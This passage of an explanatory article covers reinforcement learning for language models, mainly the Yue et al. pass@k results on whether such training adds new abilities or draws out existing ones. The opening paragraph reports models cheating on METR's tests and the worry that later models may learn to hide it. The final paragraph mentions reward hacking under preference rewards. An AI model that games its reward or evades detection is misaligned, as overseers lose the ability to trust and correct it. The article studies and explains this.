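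These tests used a finished model, so they don't show what taught it to cheat. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But a developer who used such tests as a training reward, without detecting the cheating, would give the cheating attempts full reward. Penalising detected cheating would help, though it would also favour any cheating that the detector missed. METR worries that if future models misbehave much less, this could be because they have learned to avoid detection.

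### Adding ability or drawing it out

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with automatic checks gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. They gave each model k attempts at every problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt was right, a measure called pass@k.

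A model can improve on single attempts while getting worse by this measure. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of its attempts. With 256 attempts at each problem, it has a 99% chance of solving that problem at least once. After training, it solves the first problem on 60% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 2% to 30%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

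Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The table shows their results for the open model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems kept out of training.

| Training steps | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Results in programming and visual reasoning were similar. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a trained version of the model solved 19 at least once, and the base model solved the same 19 and four more. The researchers concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

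Lucky guesses could inflate such figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and usually found at least one valid solution. Passing a full set of programming tests by guessing is also almost impossible.

Their explanation is that a language model can produce so many different texts that it has to rely on what it learned in its initial training, because attempts that depart far from this are usually nonsense and earn no reward. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started from scratch and had far fewer moves to choose from. The researchers found that imitating a stronger model's reasoning did extend a model's range, presumably because this supplies solutions it would not have produced itself.

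The evidence for a fixed limit is weaker than the headline finding suggests. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, and three produced models that scored slightly above the base model's 69.1% at 256 attempts. The longest training run they tabulated had 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they leave open whether much more training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base version. A curriculum usually orders problems by difficulty. This could help because a model that has mastered easier problems may begin to solve harder ones occasionally, which gives training a success to reinforce.

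DeepSeek's account supports parts of both positions. Its researchers say that R1-Zero developed new reasoning strategies during training, but also that the base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code and could already generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

If training mostly draws out existing ability, human ratings could also draw it out wherever raters can recognise a good answer. The base model in the table answered 69% of the problems correctly at least once in 256 attempts, so a rater who could pick out those correct answers would provide the feedback training needs. In that case, neither human ratings nor automatic checks would take the model far beyond what it could already do occasionally.

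Long training may add new ability, but only if the reward stays accurate as the policy changes a great deal, which favours automatic checks. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero with automatic checks for 10,400 steps, but used preference rewards for only 400 steps of R1's training because they found that more could lead to reward hacking.
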